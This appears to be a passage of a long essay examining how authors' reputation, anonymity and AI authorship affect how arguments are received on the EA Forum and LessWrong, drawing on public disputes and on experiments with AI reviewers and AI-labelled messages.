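People may not know when they are deferring. In the discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that advertised the survey, a commenter argued that technical reasons can be an excuse. A listener can hear that AI is a certain number of years away because of XYZ and think the reasons persuaded them, when in fact the speaker did. Clarke admitted to doing this often. The commenter on *Broad timelines* who tried to report what they believed before deferring to anyone also found it hard to separate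 their own view from deference, because they had formed it by talking to many people.

The survey doesn't show whether this deference was a mistake, and it didn't collect respondents' reasons. Following Cotra may have been sensible, since Cotra had studied the question far more than most respondents. Respondents answered a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the names at the top would probably be different now. No later survey of the same kind seems to have appeared.

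### Merit or rank

Many members of these communities believe they judge ideas with little regard to rank. *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* argues that a post there is likely to get more substantial replies than an ordinary academic's article in a minor journal. It gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which changed its cost-effectiveness analyses partly because of a forum post. A member of LessWrong's team answered Czynski by listing writers, including TurnTrout and Kokotajlo, who had arrived since the site's relaunch and earned a reputation through their posts.

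One newcomer complained that LessWrong users dismiss long, unfamiliar posts by people without status as "political" or "entry-level", but are patient with similar material from established authors. Another user, who switched from a real name to a new pseudonym, noticed that people responded to their comments differently at first and that the difference faded with time. This comes close to comparing the same author under two names, but the comments were different and the user relied only on their own impression.

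Both sides could be right, because a forum can be much more open to unknown authors than academia is and still favour famous ones. Each side's examples are a poor guide to what usually happens, since the newcomers who succeeded are easy to list and most of those who failed have left. When Czynski complained about big names, a commenter asked for a few high-quality posts by lesser-known users with strangely low votes, and nobody in the discussion supplied any. But if good posts by unknown authors do go unread, few people would be able to name them.

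Style is another possible explanation. A commenter on *Do Anglo EAs care less about the opinions of non-Anglo EAs?* thought that names mattered less than how harshly forum users treat small grammatical errors and any departure from the forum's usual dispassionate tone. If so, editing a newcomer's post might help it, but putting a famous name on it wouldn't help much.

Blind ratings could distinguish between these explanations if experts scored the arguments and the writing separately. The sample should include posts by established authors and randomly chosen first posts, including those that moderators rejected. Comparing how many people read similarly rated posts, and what share of those readers upvoted, would show whether newcomers mainly struggle to get noticed or are also judged more harshly.

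Posts that appear on both the EA Forum and LessWrong offer an easier test of how reputation affects votes. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* collected 189 such posts from March to September 2025 and used their topic and EA Forum karma to predict their LessWrong karma. The text and the author's name are the same on both sites, but some authors are well known on only one. Adding each author's previous karma on both sites to the model would show whether posts do relatively better where the author has more standing. The result would still need careful interpretation, since authors tend to write for the audience they know and many people read both forums.

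The most convincing evidence would come from established authors who volunteered to let a coin flip decide whether each new post appeared under their usual name or a new pseudonym. They could reveal the pseudonyms after a month. Both forums already allow pseudonyms, so this would add little deception. If karma varied as much as in Gwern's sample, about 30 posts would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the author's usual name doubled a post's karma, after subtracting authors' automatic votes for their own posts. If the posts did equally well under both names, newcomers' difficulties would probably come more from what they write than from their lack of reputation.

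## Case reports: how critiques from insiders, outsiders and anonymous authors were received

Until established authors volunteer for a test like that, the most detailed evidence of how these communities treat critics comes from a few public disputes. A respected outsider, two academics, a group of anonymous authors and a pseudonymous physicist each published long critiques that drew prominent replies.

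These cases can't measure the effect of reputation, because the texts differ in subject, tone and quality. The cases are also unusually famous, so they omit critiques that readers ignored, which leave little record beyond a low vote count, and critiques that their authors were too nervous to publish. But the replies do show when readers asked about the author and what they wanted to know.

### Holden Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

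The Singularity Institute was a charity that wanted to stop a future AI, vastly more intelligent than people, from destroying humanity. Readers of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, kept asking whether the institute deserved donations. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) said no. Karnofsky was an outsider to AI research, but he was GiveWell's co-executive director, so his opinion could affect the institute's income.

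The institute hoped to work out a goal that a superintelligent AI could safely pursue. Karnofsky objected that nobody could test such a goal before the world depended on it. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. Karnofsky also objected that an AI needn't pursue a goal at all. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Karnofsky called a system like this a tool, and used "agent" for a system that carries out its top-scoring action. In its publications, the institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent.

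Readers could check that last point against the publications, two of which Karnofsky discussed. They couldn't check the 90% figure, and Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for it. LessWrong users would probably have been less patient with such a figure from a new user, especially one who warned that they might not read all the comments.

Some of the institute's supporters had earlier dismissed these objections as "layman's misunderstandings". Karnofsky long thought they could be right, but he changed his mind after many discussions with supporters and well-informed non-supporters. The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the post and said that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute hadn't answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky quoted this at the top of the post, so readers saw the concession before the argument, and it's hard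 to tell which impressed them more.

In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published full replies by September. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* calls the original post "excellent" and proposes discussing each objection separately so that none gets lost. One commenter on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* suspected that the institute could raise more money by communicating less, but thought this would conflict with its aim of making people more rational.

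The two sides never fully agreed, which Karnofsky attributed partly to deep differences in worldview, but they kept talking. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Karnofsky asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who was doing what at the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2022, forum users were naming Karnofsky among the people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

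LessWrong could evidently welcome severe criticism from outside the field, but few outsiders have Karnofsky's standing, and the institute had a financial reason to answer. The earlier dismissals of similar objections are the best hint that standing mattered, though the objections may also have become clearer by the time he wrote them up.

### Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp

In December 2021 Cremer and Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a paper about the study of existential risks, such as human extinction. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on one set of ideas, which they called the techno-utopian approach. Both were academics working on the subject, and Cremer considered them early-career researchers within the community.

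Most of the hostility came before publication, and the evidence for it is Cremer's account on the EA Forum. The published paper was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the authors had picked about half of these reviewers because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others accused the authors of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication. Senior scholars said privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding. Cremer didn't know whether they were right, but reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

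Readers couldn't assess this account as they could the paper, because it describes private conversations with people Cremer didn't name. Cremer also wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That impression is based on about 20 people, and the most committed reviewers may also have known the criticised work best.

Cremer also complained that reviewers demanded far more evidence for the paper's case for democracy than the community had ever demanded for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If so, the paper's reception may have depended on whose work it criticised rather than on who wrote it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the author fixed and changing whose work the paper criticises. Some extra demand for evidence would be reasonable,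 though, since readers should require more evidence for claims they find unlikely.

The public reception was much warmer. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said it was painful to hear what the authors had gone through and offered to fund other in-depth critics. Another user called this response beautifully accepting. But MacAskill had only skimmed the paper and didn't discuss its argument. His reply may make it easier for others to publish critiques, but it doesn't help readers judge whether this critique was right.

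### Anonymous authors on Redwood Research and Conjecture

The series *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* began in March 2023 with a critique of Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety. Its authors posted from an account called Omega and said they included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. They would have liked to sign the critique but thought this would be "professionally unwise". They also told readers not to assume the authors had nothing to gain.

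Their nervousness was understandable. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had provided $20 million of Redwood's roughly $21 million in funding, and the authors were also questioning Open Philanthropy's judgement.

The critics argued that Redwood had produced too little for its funding, employed too few senior machine-learning researchers and treated staff badly. Readers could check the first two claims against public grants, papers and career histories, but for the third they had to trust the critics' reports of confidential conversations.

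The replies mostly addressed the argument. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, agreed that its output was too low and said its most important mistake had been growing too quickly. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both well known, had already warned him about this several times in private, so the anonymous authors were making an existing criticism public. Thomas rejected other claims, including that Redwood hadn't studied earlier research before its first big project. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI a larger grant, and the authors corrected their text.

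Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, also defended the ability of its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, whom he personally judged to be on a par with research scientists at a top university. Some of the anonymous authors then raised their own opinion of Shlegeris. Deferring to Steinhardt was probably sensible, because he had worked with the team and knew what good researchers look like. The same comment from a burner account would have carried very little weight. Because the authors had hidden their names, they could not support their own claims in this way.

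That became a bigger problem in June, when they criticised Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London. They called its research low quality, advised most people to work elsewhere and questioned whether its chief executive was trustworthy. Their most serious accusation was that the company described itself differently to investors, charitable funders and government officials. They based this on sources who had asked for confidentiality.

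Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. The company said most of the post came from leaked private discussions. The authors replied that over 90% came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture also suspected that a disagreement about strategy had turned into an attack on its reputation.

One commenter pointed out that because the authors were anonymous, they couldn't use any trust they might have earned through their work in AI safety to vouch for claims whose evidence was ambiguous. Another worried that readers would give the post too much weight because its authors said they were experienced, which nobody could confirm.

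This second commenter also shows that discussion of an anonymous critique can change minds. At first the commenter thought the advice against working at Conjecture was unjustified. Another user asked which of the factual claims were false, and argued that a negative recommendation shouldn't need more evidence than a positive one. The commenter eventually accepted the advice and objected only to its wording. The authors revised the advice to say which people might still do well at Conjecture.

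The anonymous authors relied on status too. They complained that Conjecture had presented its staff to officials as experts with stature in the field. When someone asked what this meant, the authors cited the quality of Conjecture's research and the impressions of senior researchers, and ranked several other organisations above it. A researcher at one of those organisations replied that nobody should defer to them over someone from Conjecture just because of where they worked.

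*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* defends the accused. Its author wanted to know what the critics stood to gain and whether they were competent to judge research. The author suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could examine an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and biases. This post also came from a burner account. One reader concluded that fear of criticising people must run deeper than they had expected, and that Omega had been right to stay anonymous. The author saw no inconsistency and was willing to go through such a check if somebody set one up.

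A panel could share some of what readers would learn from an anonymous critic's name without revealing the name. It wouldn't settle the accusations against Conjecture unless it also interviewed the confidential sources. Because the field is so small, the panel might also include someone the critic had reason to fear.

*Omega's Shortform* describes how one of the authors took the reception hard. Some comments made this author feel suspected of deceit, and the author thought people might have phrased things differently to a named author. That may be true, but the Conjecture post was also harsher than the Redwood one. One reader who had upvoted it found it more judgemental and too intrusive. Another strongly disagreed with both critiques but still offered to help with future ones.

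The account gained a reputation without using real names. When Manifund, a funding platform, was later deciding whether to fund Apollo Research, it asked for Omega's opinion. By then Omega had answered many comments in detail and logged its corrections in public, so Manifund had a record to judge Omega by. The series seems to have stopped after the first two critiques, and one reader regretted that nobody was doing more of this kind of reporting.

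### titotal and the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) examined the calculations behind it. The author, a pseudonymous computational physicist, claimed no expertise in AI. The post earned at least 286 karma on the EA Forum.

Some of its criticisms require no trust in the author. The forecasters measured AI by the longest task it could complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human would need. They put this at 15 minutes in 2025. In one version of their model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The number of months needed for n doublings is then:

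t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so t never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinite task length before the end of 2029, no matter how little AI could do at the start.

Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. One of the forecasters used roughly that length as the threshold for a "superhuman coder". On this curve, AI reaches that threshold in about 29 months. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks lasting less than a nanosecond, it would need 40 more doublings, but these would add only about 15 months. A Reddit user tried something similar in the forecasters' code, starting from 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

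Anyone can check this with a calculator, so it hardly matters who pointed it out. Deciding whether the model is bad requires more judgement. titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down might still work for a few years, but saw no good evidence for this one. According to *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, titotal in several places demanded too close a match with past data.

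Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* reports that Lifland disagreed about method but promised several changes to the write-up, including the removal of one argument. In it, the forecasters had taken the fact that companies now release models sooner after training them as evidence that progress was accelerating, but shorter delays make progress between models look faster than it was. Shortly before the critique came out, Lifland had also released an improved model that dealt with some of the objections, though titotal thought most of them still applied.

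*The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had already experimented with the same code. They had found the accelerating curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero, but hadn't discovered how strangely it behaved. They were also already a fan of titotal's work, so the pseudonym had a reputation with them. Another reader found titotal's post illuminating despite not following some of the modelling criticisms on a quick read, and took much of the mathematics on trust.

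Several people objected to the word "bad" in the title of titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timeline forecasts. In the discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, someone who had worked on *AI 2027* said the team had tried much harder than titotal to present its work in a way that would succeed only if its claims were true. Someone else replied that a narrower title would have misdescribed a post with so many separate complaints. People could argue about the tone without knowing titotal's real name.

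Omega and titotal both hid their legal names, but readers had more reason to ask who Omega was. Omega reported what confidential sources said, and readers would have had good reason to doubt those reports if the people behind the name had turned out to work for a rival of Conjecture. The forecasters' curve reached infinity after 45 months whether or not titotal had a grudge against them. The difference in reception may also have other causes, since titotal was better known and didn't accuse anyone of dishonesty.

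### Is the fear of retaliation justified?

Early in 2023, before either of Omega's critiques, EA Forum users argued about why so many critics were using burner accounts. One user thought they had benefited overall from criticising eleven organisations. An employee of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said that it hires mainly on test task results and doesn't hold downvoted comments against people. Shlegeris, whose organisation would soon face anonymous critics, argued that people's wish to hide their names wasn't strong evidence that they needed to.

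Others doubted that anonymous authors feared for their careers. One commenter suspected that people claim this fear because it sounds more sympathetic than a fear of funny looks. Another user had a burner account to hide from journalists, but was happy to express the same views at local meetings.

One user said an influential person had refused to support their project because of their opinions, and had told them so. Another cited an abandoned proposal to track conference attendees. A critic of the movement said leaders' promises not to punish anyone were probably empty. Someone replied that GiveWell had liked this critic's work enough to start a contest for more like it, and had paid the critic tens of thousands of dollars.

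These stories are a poor guide to how common retaliation is, because critics who prospered can say so under their own names, while someone who lost a grant may not know why or may not dare to say. The two sides' accounts are also more compatible than they sound. If one critical post in fifty led to its author losing a job or a grant, the other forty-nine critics could truthfully report no harm, yet the risk might still deter someone who depends on a single funder. The fear of retaliation seems reasonable for some people, even though there is little evidence that forum posts often end careers.

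Fear of retaliation can also reinforce itself. One user described an information cascade in which a few stories of retaliation lead people to post anonymously, and others then take the anonymous posts as proof of danger.

### Do insiders dismiss outsiders' work?

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because of who made it. A supporter of Forrest Landry made an accusation of this kind. Landry, who has a background in analytical philosophy, argues that AI more capable than humans can't remain safe in the long term. The supporter said that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, read an overview of the argument lightly and judged it to be "crankery". The supporter blamed a long list of biases, including loyalty to the field's belief that the problem is hard but solvable.

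Another user found this implausible because Christiano often said how useful hard evidence against a current approach would be, and he would probably be delighted by a correct proof that safe AI was impossible. Landry's supporter admitted that the main obstacle was rewriting the proof in language AI safety researchers would understand, but also wanted readers to work through unfamiliar terms before judging the conclusion.

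If this was reactive devaluation, Christiano would have taken the same overview more seriously from a colleague, but nobody tested that. A claim of complete certainty in unfamiliar language might put off a busy expert whoever made it. If few such proofs are sound, experts will waste most of the time they spend reading them carefully. The dismissal of Karnofsky's objections as a layman's mistakes is better evidence that insiders sometimes discount outsiders unfairly, because the institute's own director later conceded that the objections were correct or had no clear answer.

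But if experts decide quickly to save time, other people should give their verdicts less weight. A light reading can justify Christiano in moving on, but it does much less to show that the argument is wrong. Readers who repeat his verdict as though he had checked the proof are relying on a check that nobody made.

Outsiders can make the decision easier by putting something short and checkable first. A sceptical reader can confirm with one division that titotal's curve ends after 45 months, and then has a reason to continue. Landry's supporter asked for patience before offering anything comparable. Some arguments may be impossible to break into small pieces, and then somebody has to pay for the reading. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted $170,000 for Landry's work, and a small part of that would have paid for several weeks of a competent critic's time.

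## Experiments with AI systems as reviewers and as named authors

An AI system can do a version of a competent person's careful reading for much less money. AI systems also suit experiments on reputation because a model retains nothing between separate conversations. An experimenter can have it rate the same text thousands of times and change only the name. Popov (2026) paid about $36 for 10,944 such ratings in *Same Text, Different Filename*. Huber and colleagues, by contrast, had to approach about 3,300 people to test a single paper, because each reviewer could see it under only one name.

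Ten thousand ratings from one model are more like repeated answers from a single reviewer than answers from ten thousand different people. They can reveal a tiny effect in that model and those texts, but they can't establish whether the effect would occur with other models or texts.

### The audit of GPT-4o-mini

In an early attempt, the 2024 AgentReview simulation, language models played the reviewers, authors and area chairs of a conference. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave it ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, and invented 40 authors whose names suggested different genders and ethnic groups. Each author's affiliation varied among Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states.

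The model assessed every combination of paper, author and university 50 times on each of five questions, acting as the journal's editor for two and as a specialist reviewer for three. With some anonymous runs for comparison, this produced 402,500 responses. The model could identify who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently from earlier drafts and press coverage in its training data. The team therefore removed the names and reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify who wrote them.

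A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%, which is less than one point for a paper scoring 80 out of 100. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, though this result only just reached statistical significance. That changes the odds by a factor of about 1.08, compared with 1.58 for human reviewers at the WSDM conference. But all ten papers had already been published in a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker submissions.

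They report that revealing an author's identity cut rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This is their most striking figure, but it is less certain because only 500 reviews were anonymous, and about 41 of those recommended rejection. By a rough calculation, the true rejection rate for anonymous reviews could be from about 6% to 10%, so revealing the author may have made no difference.

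On average, gender and race changed quality scores by 0.3% or less. Howell and colleagues also looked for effects within particular groups, which required many tests. If 40 independent effects are all zero, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The team therefore applied the Holm correction, which ranks the results by strength and compares the strongest result's p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on.

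In separate analyses of prestigious and less prestigious universities, only 3 of the 40 gender and race estimates remained statistically significant, and all three were penalties of 0.3% or less in the editor's scores. Black authors at prestigious universities had seemed to face a rejection rate 1.2 points higher, but the p value for that result rose from 0.027 to 0.914. In separate analyses of each scientific field, two more small effects remained significant, both in the social sciences.

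One larger result did hold up. Women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejections.

Howell and colleagues call these differences bias because the texts were identical, but a reviewer who sees one version can't inspect the laboratory behind it, so the university could be fair evidence about whether the data are sound. A second exercise gives better evidence of bias. A related OpenAI model invented CVs for the same authors, and 31% of the women and 55% of the men had tenure in them, compared with about 41% and 54% nationally. Tenure was also far more common in the CVs of people at prestigious universities, although in reality it is more common at less research-intensive ones. If a reviewing model relies on similar associations, it will give names the wrong weight.

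### Prestige and filenames in newer models

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. They had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, and added one sentence to the models' instructions saying the paper came from either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution. In the ICLR 2026 simulation, four of five models also gave higher scores to papers whose authors they took to be well known.

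Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that authors' affiliations had almost no effect on reviews by two open-weight models. The models reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 submissions with the affiliations removed, replaced by leading departments, or replaced by invented, small-sounding institutions.

| Test | Model | Change with a prestigious affiliation | Change with an obscure affiliation |
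|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Alharbi | Pixtral-Large | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The changes are in points on a ten-point scale, compared with the same papers without an affiliation.

Alharbi's result may have more to do with how poorly these two models judged the quality of papers. They found only 12% of 145 errors that Alharbi had planted. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers 3.4 on average and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models gave almost everything between 7 and 8. Scores this uniform leave little room for favouritism to appear. They may also conceal a preference. Howell and colleagues describe an audit of nine models in which biases that were faint in the final scores reappeared in the probabilities the models gave to each possible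 score.

Popov tested more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. They rated the writing in four unpublished texts by Popov from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". On average, Claude and Gemini rated the texts about 0.05 points lower under Chen's name than under Sergey's, and GPT gave both the same rating.

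These averages hide larger effects in opposite directions on different texts. Gemini rated a sample exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Popov then ran a larger experiment on 90 AI-written texts to measure how consistent a filename's effect was across texts. The consistent part made up about 63% of the variation for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% for Claude. An audit that reports one average per name could therefore miss most of the effect of names on Claude's ratings.

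The effect also depended on how the model received the text. When Popov pasted the exam answer and its filename into the prompt, Claude rated it about 0.7 points higher if the filename credited Claude than if it credited nobody. The difference disappeared when Popov supplied the text through another program. When Popov uploaded it as a file, crediting Claude lowered the rating by about 0.3 points.

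### What a model's reaction shows about people

A model trained on human writing may have learned human attitudes to prestige. It may also be responding to a hint, since telling a reviewer that a paper comes from a lesser-known institution seems to imply that this should affect the score. Wang and colleagues put the affiliation in the instructions and found large effects, whereas Alharbi changed the affiliations on the manuscripts and found almost none. The two experiments also used different models and papers, so the hint explanation needs a direct test, such as giving one model the same affiliation in its instructions on some runs and in an ordinary byline on others.

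The models' reactions don't closely match people's. GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 penalised obscure institutions almost three times as much as they rewarded famous ones, whereas among human reviewers of the finance paper, the Nobel laureate's name helped more than the junior author's name hurt. Researchers can use these experiments to decide what to test on people, but not as a substitute for those tests.

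If people rely on AI reviewers, the reviewers' habits matter in their own right. Popov notes that in 2026 leading economics journals began using an AI tool to check papers' technical quality. An AI review can also contain information that the author's name doesn't. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that finance papers with a model score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of three top journals within two years, after adjusting for the authors' reputations. A forum could use such scores to choose which newcomers' posts deserve a person's time. It is also easier to hide the author's name from a model than from regular readers, provided the model doesn't recognise the work.

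### Messages credited to an AI

Other experiments name an AI as the author and measure how people react. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read one message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies. Few people hold strong views about these policies, which included letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

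Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The increase was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. It was almost identical with the AI label and with no label. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Most participants believed the labels, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

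The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect of the AI label. The 95% interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8, so the AI label could have removed more than a quarter of the message's effect. Compared with no label, it is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth. Both labels called the author an expert, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, so readers might react differently to an unchecked essay from an ordinary chatbot.

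### Rating a text and being moved by it

People often judge a text to be worse when it is labelled as AI-written. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, studied creative writing in 16 experiments with 27,000 participants. According to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, people persistently gave lower ratings to writing they believed an AI had produced, partly because it seemed less authentic. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a test with literary passages whose authorship labels were sometimes swapped. People favoured the passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and 13 AI models favoured them by 34.3 points.

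Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the texts they used. Many people value authenticity in a story, but it matters less in an explanation of drug imports. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar split within one experiment. In it, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but hardly changed support for it.

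The result on support is weaker than it looks because everyone read some version of the article and the researchers asked about support only afterwards. If the article persuaded no one, the label could not have made it less persuasive. The American experiment is better evidence because it measured support before and after.

Still, a rating can reflect whether the author seems sincere or deserves credit, so a reader can mark an essay down even when a fact in it has changed their mind. Most evidence on famous names comes from ratings, votes and recommendations, and the effect on what readers believe could be considerably smaller. It could also be larger when a text offers little evidence, because readers then have only the author to judge by.

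Forum readers, unlike these participants, can skip a labelled essay. If the label halves the number of readers, it halves the essay's total influence, even if the essay's effect on each reader stays the same.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, used material closer to a forum argument. Their 505 American participants judged the logic of short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. The table shows the average rating of the fallacious comments on a five-point scale.

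| Stated author | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None stated | 2.40 |

The human labels made people more lenient than no label did, and people who saw them also spent less time on the task. An AI label didn't make people harsher than no label did. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, so the human labels helped the bad arguments. The labels made little difference to the ratings of three AI models that judged the same comments. The labels were in the models' instructions, so a prominent hint doesn't always sway a model.

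### Whether readers may discount AI-assisted essays

EA Forum users have argued about how to treat essays written with AI. One position is that signs of AI use may help readers decide whether to open an essay, but that anyone who still holds it to a higher standard after reading it is prejudiced. The opposing side compares two warning signs. A silly font may make an essay look unserious, but readers learn nothing more from the font once they have read the text. A paper by a researcher known for faking data deserves suspicion even after a careful reading, because readers can't see how the researcher got the numbers.

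AI use is sometimes more like the second case. A model may invent a source that looks real, or make a weak argument more persuasive than most human writers could. When a thoughtful person leaves a gap in an argument, readers may assume that the person considered it and had an answer, but that assumption is riskier if an AI wrote the passage. The other side accepted some of this, but still thought an essay that holds up on its merits should face similar scrutiny whoever wrote it.

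That reply is stronger when readers can check more of the argument. A critique with working code and real references deserves little discount for having an AI author. Refusing to read it can still be a sensible way to save time if most AI-written posts are poor.

AI writing can also make authors' names more useful as evidence. In the earlier worked example, passing the quick check raised an unknown author's chance of being right from 20% to 40%. If AI polish let 70% of unsound critiques pass instead of 30%, a pass would raise that chance to only 22%. An established author who is known to write without AI would still reach 80%, so the justified gap between them would grow from 40 points to 58. This would also hurt newcomers who write their own posts, unless readers could tell that they did.

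Labels may not help readers adjust their trust by the right amount. In the American experiment, people who knew that an AI had written the message were persuaded about as much as everyone else. Readers who intend to be sceptical of AI-written arguments may therefore be less sceptical than they think. The EA Forum's mildest label, "Partly AI-written", might not lower trust much either. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and they trusted it almost as much as "human". Forum regulars have seen many more poor AI-written posts than those participants, so they may be warier.

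In forecasting, an AI can earn a reputation because a platform can score its forecasts the same way it scores a person's. If an AI has a good record on similar questions, readers who dismiss its forecast only because an AI made it are ignoring evidence.

One bot's good record doesn't show that other AI systems can forecast well. Popov's results are another reason for caution, since the same model can behave differently depending on how it receives a text. A person who posts an AI-assisted forecast could name the exact system and link to its scores on similar questions. Those scores would be better evidence than an AI label, and often better than the poster's name.
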